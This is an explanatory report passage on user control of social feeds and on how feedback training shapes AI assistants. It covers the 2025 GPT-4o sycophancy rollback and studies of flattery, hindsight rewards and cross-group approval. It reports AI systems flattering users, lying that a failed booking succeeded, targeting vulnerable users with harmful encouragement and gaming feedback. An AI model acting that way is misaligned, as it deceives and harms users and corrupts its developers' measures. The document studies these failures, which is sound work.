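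A request to Instagram and a choice of feed on Bluesky may look alike to the user, but they give the user different amounts of power. On Instagram, Meta still decides how much the request counts. Suppose its software used the formula

Score = predicted engagement + w·(match with the user's request)

and a user asked for fewer posts about football. A football post might have a predicted engagement of 0.9 and a match of −1, and a gardening post 0.5 and 0. If Meta sets w at 0.3, the football post still wins, 0.6 to 0.5. At w = 0.5 it loses, 0.4 to 0.5. The user doesn't know w and can't change it. Mozilla's study of YouTube's buttons found that a company's software may respond only weakly to an explicit request.

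If the builder of a Bluesky feed ignores complaints about football, users can switch to another builder's feed and keep the same account and friends. The risk of losing users gives the builder a reason to respond, though a hobbyist who earns nothing from the feed may not care.

Independent builders can also abuse their position. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to promote an agenda without telling its readers. Publishing every feed's rule would make such changes easier to notice, but spammers could then see which keywords to put in their posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of what a feed includes and leaves out.

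Bluesky still has a good deal of control. In 2024 its servers held 98.9 percent of users' data, and it decides how prominently the app displays custom feeds. It can also see which posts people open or scroll past. It has recently begun giving feed builders such data about their own feeds, and one creator said this had made "real recommendation work" possible. The developer of a feed-building tool would have preferred that nobody collect the data, and feared that companies would use it for personalized ads.

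### Third-party tools on closed platforms

The companies that run other large platforms can often block third-party tools they dislike. Facebook's lawsuit put Power Ventures, which combined feeds from several networks, out of business. In 2020, Facebook threatened to block a New York University tool that collected political ads from volunteers' accounts, because the tool could also access their friends' posts.

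High prices for access can stop an outside tool, just as a lawsuit can. An app called Block Party let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive tweet. After Musk bought Twitter, the company charged so much for access that Block Party dropped this feature.

Zuckerman and Brickman want to change the law, and Zuckerman has also asked a federal court to stop Meta from blocking a new version of Unfollow Everything, a tool that automatically unfollows a Facebook user's friends and pages. His argument relies on Section 230, a 1996 law that makes it US policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received". The court told him he could resume the case once he had working software. Even if he wins, Meta could still make the tool difficult to build by refusing access or obscuring its own code.

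Platforms have a better reason to object to some tools. Grayjay, an app that combines videos from eight services, removes YouTube's ads. Its users benefit, but YouTube and the people who make the videos lose income. YouTube has sent Grayjay's developer two letters demanding that it stop. Zuckerman and Brickman would therefore weigh each tool's effects on everyone involved. They would also require large platforms to offer outside developers affordable access, priced at a reasonable multiple of what it costs them to provide.

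Hogg and colleagues expect middleware to be encouraged by the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large companies to work with other services. The Digital Services Act's right to a feed without profiling is narrower, because the platform still provides that feed.

### What choice does not correct

By September 2026, For You had become the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. It finds people who like the same posts as the user and recommends other posts they liked. Because likes are a form of engagement, many of the users with the most freedom to avoid engagement-based ranking still chose a version of it.

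For You still differs from the usual feed. It relies on likes, which are closer to approval than watch time or replies are, so a post gains nothing by starting an argument. According to Connected Places, people can also adjust the feed's settings on a public website and see what it would show somebody else. Because its users chose it, their use of it is better evidence of what they want than their use of a default would be.

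Letting users choose their ranking can correct one that serves the company at their expense, if they notice the problem and a better ranking is available. Choice may also help people with unusual interests, since a company that must please the average user with one ranking has less reason to serve a small group well. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which a choice of algorithms benefited both users and the providers of niche content.

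Choice is a weaker remedy for the potato-chip problem, because people can pick a feed on reflection and swipe to another on impulse a minute later. Someone might pin a calm feed of long articles but still spend most evenings on For You. Zhou and colleagues interviewed only people who make feeds, so their study can't show how common this is or whether readers find the feeds they choose more worthwhile.

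Users also have little reason to choose a feed that leaves out posts they enjoy but that harm others. A feed ranked by cross-group approval, for instance, would mostly attract people who already want to understand the other side. Similarly, Tournesol, a browser extension that recommends YouTube videos based on volunteers' comparisons of which are better, can improve recommendations only for people who install it.

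## User feedback in ChatGPT and the sycophancy rollback of April 2025

User feedback on a social media feed can change which existing posts people see, but feedback on an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can change the content itself, because the assistant writes its own answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is an unusually well-documented case of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

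### From ratings to a reward

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage they use people's judgments. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It typically gives each answer a score r, so that

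P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A process called reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to write answers with high scores.

This procedure can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, which gives the flattering answer a score about 0.2 higher. If training only maximized the score, the assistant would learn to flatter every time, even though 45 percent of raters preferred candor. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

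According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several rewards in training, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, or liked by users. The weights matter as much as they do in a feed's value function. In an invented example, a candid answer about a business plan earns 0.8 from the main reward and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If the total reward is the main reward plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up, training favors the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.5.

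Training automatically adjusts an assistant to produce whatever the reward favors, while publishers adapt to a feed on their own. After Facebook's 2018 change, they had to notice what the new formula rewarded before they could write angrier posts.

A thumbs-up is also closer to a "like" than to a survey response about whether something was worth the user's time. People usually give it right after reading an answer, before acting on any advice in it. Only users who feel like pressing the button respond, whereas feed companies can choose at random whom to survey.

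### The April update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

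Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which gives a fuller account of how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and gave the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to some users in a randomized test, much as a platform tests a new ranking formula. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees.

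The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team said HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

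OpenAI went ahead with the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Facebook had weakened its "bad for the world" demotion after sessions fell. Both companies gave more weight to a measure of use than to a concern that was harder to quantify.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

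In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It described the version it restored as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, which was released in March. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

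OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release based on qualitative evidence, even if randomized tests look good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. But managers must still be willing to accept lower measured use because a few colleagues think something is wrong.

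Short tests had also misled feed companies, though usually by showing a loss that later became a gain. HH showed an apparent gain in testing but drew a backlash after release, possibly because praise feels less valuable once people discover that everyone gets it. People in a small test see only their own conversations, but after a public release users compare screenshots. However, the backlash came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the company withdrew HH too soon to learn whether most people would have stopped using it.

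### Return visits as a measure of success

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began systematically tracking how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users finish what they came to do, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks how regularly people come back, which it treats as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, gave the Times the same explanation, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

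Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since someone who gets a bad recipe or broken code may go elsewhere next time. But as in the potato-chip model, people may keep returning to a product that does them little good, or even harms them if they overestimate its value. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to come back the next day, and a company that judges its product by daily users would count the visit as a success.

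OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less validating and better at pushing back against delusions. The company also introduced reminders to take breaks and said ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than answer them. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5 percent by year's end. Also in October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

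With a target for daily users, a team working on ChatGPT's personality had a number to improve, and flattery was one known way to improve it. People also come back for faster or more accurate answers, so the target does not prove that OpenAI would accept more flattery to reach it.

### Why people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people recognize sycophancy as a fault when it concerns their own behavior. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49 percent more often. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51 percent of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them.

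The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, such as a dispute over household responsibilities. Online readers had judged the person in each story to be wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the readers' criticism. In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm the participant's actions or to disapprove of them.

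The table shows how much the flattering version changed the average answer, in points on scales with a maximum of 7:

| | Imagined conflict, reply from an AI | Imagined conflict, reply from an AI or supposed human | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
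| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the flattering answers, which made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also trusted the flattering source more and often described it as objective or fair. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to these judgments, so giving ChatGPT a cooler personality would not necessarily make its advice more honest.

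The choice in the experiments was starker than the one a developer faces. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would dislike such an adviser without wanting flattery, and the study had no balanced chatbot for comparison. Some participants in the live chat may also have been right about their conflicts, in which case an apology was not obviously the better outcome. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, which avoid this problem because outside readers had already judged them.

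### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, studied conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

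Claude itself classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The potential for seriously distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for seriously distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for seriously distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subjects, so generous ratings for conversations about relationships do not fully explain it.

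According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated their conversations favorably. Asking for ratings later might therefore identify advice that people come to regret, but not mistakes they never discover.

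This evidence is observational. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who wants an assistant to take their side may also be easier to please in general.

Sharma and colleagues therefore directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgment, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. Choosing from more answers did not make problematic ones much more or less common. The preference model lacked the strong preference for such answers that thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not steer the selection away from them either.

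### Training on feedback from a vulnerable minority

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when developers repeatedly train a model on users' ratings. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and supply the feedback. After each round, they trained the assistant to write more answers like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

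In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people in therapy-like conversations wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

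The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users "gameable". These users rewarded such encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to recognize the gameable users from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Harm to a small group is easy to miss in a launch test. If an assistant misbehaves in 2 percent of conversations, a tester who reads 50 chosen at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing no problem (0.98⁵⁰). Average satisfaction will also rise, because the users who receive the harmful answers like them. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the harm either.

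Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips so they would not find out about the failure.

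The researchers told the models simulating users to give bad feedback, so the study cannot show how common such feedback is among real people, or how a much stronger model would respond to today's safety training. It does show that a developer cannot assume sensible ratings from most users will outweigh harmful ratings from a few, because an assistant, like a personalized feed, can give each group the answers that group rewards.

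### Chatbot use and well-being

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began studying ChatGPT's effect on well-being in the fall of 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Its lifelike voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to.

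That result does not show that heavy use made people worse off, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more often. The trial was also small compared with Facebook's research. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Facebook's surveys, the researchers could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, even if they had split the participants into just two equal groups. If voice mode had an effect as small as that of most feed changes, the trial would probably have missed it.

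Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused the crisis and how often the crisis would have happened anyway. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

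A Stanford team working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both groups tested the model's answers and did not measure whether users' lives improved.

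### What advertising changes

A flat subscription gives a company a reason to keep customers but not to prolong their conversations, since each additional answer costs it money. Advertising makes additional use more valuable to the company. If ChatGPT takes six messages to solve a problem it could have solved in three, a subscriber pays the same, but a user who sees ads may see more of them.

In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and delayed the company's advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since begun testing ads on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its low-cost subscription. The company says that ads help pay for wider access and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages.

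According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or ask the system to aim for conversions, such as purchases. The company also wants its ad systems to be accountable to "real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Payment for results weakens the incentive to keep people chatting, because a conversation that leads to no click or purchase may earn nothing. But a daily user of ChatGPT still gives advertisers more opportunities than a monthly one.

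OpenAI has promised that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers, which covers the most obvious abuse, such as recommending a sponsor's product. Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, advertising could influence how much weight the company gives return visits when it chooses its next model. *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an unsigned web page, describes an op-ed in which a departing OpenAI employee made the related argument that the business model would create pressure for compromises over time.

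As of December 2026, the August 2025 statement appears to remain OpenAI's fullest public account of how it measures ChatGPT's success. The company does not appear to have published the weight it now gives to thumbs-up ratings, or any case in which it rejected a model for flattering users even though they preferred it. Developers now rely less on ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues write that developers often add training data generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared.

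## Training assistants on later or cross-group judgments

When people press thumbs-up on an answer from ChatGPT, they usually don't yet know whether its advice will work, and their rating reflects only their own opinion. Researchers have tried two ways to get better judgments, both similar to methods tried on feeds. One is to show people the consequences of an answer before asking them to rate it. The other is to reward answers that people with different views approve of, as Community Notes does with notes.

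### Ratings with the benefit of hindsight

A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant can say how helpful it seemed, but the rating partly reflects a guess about how the purchase will turn out. An assistant can make that guess more hopeful by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings therefore teaches assistants to raise false hopes. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

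1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about three products.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A second model, called the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer considers the outcome and says which of two conversations was better.
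5. The researchers train the assistant on these choices, just as they would with ordinary ratings.

The world model can simulate the outcome without the conversation as input, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

To measure what customers really got, the researchers gave a purchase a value of −1 if it failed to meet the requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase earned the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable television costs $1,000 therefore gets 0.67. The table shows results for one small assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

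| Training | Satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a larger model simulating outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the assistant's own model simulating outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant earned almost perfect scores but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one case, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while an assistant trained with hindsight told the customer the truth.

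Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop for imaginary products with two versions of another small model:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A launch test that asked people to rate the conversation would have shown almost no difference, and the misleading version might have scored higher. The effect on flattery is less clear. On a standard test of how far an assistant shifts its answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower scores are better, the hindsight version scored 0.667 and the original model 0.685.

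### From simulated outcomes to real ones

This method suits shopping because advice can be checked against a product's specifications, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A marriage has no such specifications, so if someone asks whether to confront a spouse, the simulated outcome is only a language model's prediction of what usually happens. If that model predicts that most confrontations end badly, training on its predictions would lead the assistant to recommend silence.

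Hindsight also has to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's error shrinks as the rater sees more of the future. In simplified form,

Share of the consequences still to come after N days = γᴺ

where γ is how much each day counts relative to the day before. If γ is 0.9, only 4 percent of the consequences by weight remain after 30 days. If γ is 0.99, as it might be for a decision to leave college, 74 percent remain.

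No developer appears to have published a test of training an assistant on ratings collected days or weeks after real conversations. Feed surveys suggest some of the difficulties. Few people would answer, and those whom the assistant had harmed most might have stopped using it. Other events would also affect how things turned out, and people would never discover some of the assistant's mistakes.

Delayed ratings could help check a new model even if they are too scarce for training. In the study with 200 people, the two versions differed by about 0.8 standard deviations once people knew the outcome. About 26 answers per version would probably reveal a difference that large, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Facebook's surveys. Differences in everyday use would be smaller, because an assistant gives most people nothing to regret, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect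 many thousands of answers.

### Rewarding the lower of two scores

Hindsight changes when people judge an answer, whereas cross-group approval changes whose judgments count. Suppose an assistant can answer a question about banning cars from a city center in two ways, and that supporters and opponents of a ban rate each answer from 0 to 1:

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
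| Answer A, which argues for a ban | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Answer B, which presents evidence for both sides | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Training on the average favors A, while training on the lower score favors B. If supporters made up 80 percent of the raters, A's average would rise to 0.80, but the lower scores would not change. Training on the lower score therefore keeps a majority from outvoting a minority. It can also reward evasion. An answer that only noted that people disagree about car bans would beat B if both sides gave it 0.57.

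### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of whether a language model can write text that people with different views endorse. It describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for small groups discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

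Each participant privately writes a short opinion. One language model turns the opinions into many candidate statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and returns the winning statement. Participants then critique it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

This election differs from the lower-score rule because a statement can win even if one person dislikes it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay, notes that an earlier version of the system tried both an average and a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Both rules compare how strongly people feel, which rewards exaggeration more than rankings do.

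The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more when the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though not measurably fairer. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after critiques.

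Discussion through the machine also brought people somewhat closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as if 4 people in 100 had switched sides, but it did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. It rose about as much when groups had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the use of AI.

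People in the minority made up 29 percent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a 29 percent weight in the first statements, according to an analysis of the text. That weight rose to 36 percent after the critiques. Opinions still shifted toward the majority's side more often than toward the minority's.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The machine doesn't check facts, so if participants share a mistaken belief, the group statement may include it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a different objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organized around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as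 a fair account of their disagreement.

According to the essay, the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other part of the system. The most useful finding for anyone training an assistant is that the small, old prediction model outperformed a much larger general-purpose model that had no special training on people's rankings. This is a reason for caution about rankers such as Diverse Approval, which relied on a general-purpose model's predictions.

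### Learning from Community Notes ratings

Researchers paid for the ratings used to train the Habermas Machine. Community Notes has a much larger public record of which texts people who usually disagree both approve of. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training AI note writers on that record. Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

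In a proposed method called reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft note. Software would calculate the note's expected intercept from those predictions. The intercept is the score that determines whether X displays a note, and training would reward the AI writer for raising it.

An earlier system used such predictions to select notes, but not to train the model that wrote them. In *Supernotes* (2024), which Baxter of X co-wrote, a language model combined several proposed notes into many new drafts, and a scoring model trained on millions of ratings picked the draft that a varied audience seemed most likely to find helpful. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants rated the selected drafts above the best existing notes. They also found the drafts more helpful than ordinary AI summaries, which suggests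 that the scoring model contributed something beyond good writing.

Li and colleagues warn that a writer trained only to maximize the predicted score would settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. A more serious danger is "helpfulness hacking", their term for learning to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong.

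A writer can also raise its success rate by choosing easier subjects. Miller and colleagues explain that X lets an AI writer submit 50 notes a day if its success rate is 10 percent, but 500 if the rate is 20 percent. The rate counts notes judged "Helpful" minus those judged "Not Helpful". This limit gives writers a reason to avoid the most divisive posts. An assistant cannot choose its questions, but similar training could teach it to answer divisive ones vaguely.

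### Why candidate answers must differ

Both kinds of training depend on raters seeing answers that differ in ways they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model gives raters four secular replies, their choices will show which one they like best but not how many of them wanted a religious one.

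The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, first measured how much people's preferences vary. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests. Some sets of answers contrasted traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted personal freedom with economic and physical security. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' answers in English leaned almost entirely toward secular values and personal freedom, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

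Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, only 15 percent of these sets of four included an answer with traditional values. When the researchers instead asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent, so four times as many sets could reveal a preference for traditional answers.

The researchers could not reliably train a model to favor any of the four kinds of values using the usual candidates, even when these came from 21 different models. When they used the more varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70 to 90 percent of the time. A language model was the judge in both training and testing, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

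Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where groups disagree about the same answers. Developers could use the data either to find answers that several groups accept or to give each group the answers it prefers.

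### Where cross-group approval fails

Approval from both sides matters more for answers to contested public questions than for personal advice. A grieving believer and a grieving atheist may each be happier with a reply suited to them than with a compromise, and neither has much reason to care whether the other would approve.

Cross-group approval also does little to reduce flattery. If liberals rate a candid answer about a business plan 0.60 and a flattering one 0.80, and conservatives rate them 0.62 and 0.78, the flattering answer wins whether the system uses the average rating or the lower one. Bridging corrects for preferences that divide the groups, but people of all political views may enjoy praise. Training on approval from both groups would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. When a user asks about a quarrel, it might be more useful to seek approval from both people who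 imagine themselves as the user and people who imagine themselves as the other person.

On matters of fact, the method shares the weaknesses of Community Notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the November midterm elections had no note. Perhaps nobody had proposed a good note for many of them, so disagreement among raters isn't the only possible cause. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer had the clearest advantage over people on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist. When a developer can check an answer against such sources, rewarding accuracy directly makes more sense than rewarding agreement.

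Training an assistant on predicted approval can go wrong even when approval is the right goal. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts that both groups would rate 0.50, and a model predicts the lower of the two groups' ratings for each draft, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will be about 0.66, but people would still rate that draft 0.50. Training makes this worse if the errors follow a pattern, because the assistant can learn to write in whatever style the model overrates. On X, human raters can catch such an error before a note appears, but an assistant's answer goes straight to the user.

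### No equivalent of date order

Researchers can compare a ranked feed with the same accounts' posts in date order, but they have no similar baseline for an assistant, because every answer depends on choices made in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' leanings were weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. A company could turn off personalization and give everyone the same answer, but that answer would still reflect the company's choices. To test a new training method, researchers can compare the resulting model with the previous one or with human advisers, though neither is neutral.

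### Use in released systems

The clearest public case of such training in a released product is X's "CN Grok". According to Miller and colleagues, it is one of the models behind X's note writer, and X gave it additional training on Community Notes data. That training resembles the proposal by Li and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that X rewards the predicted intercept. X prohibits outside developers from using its content to train foundation models.

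As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it trains a general-purpose assistant on cross-group approval or simulated hindsight. Meta has released the Community Alignment data for anyone to use, but does not appear to have said whether it trains its own assistant on them.
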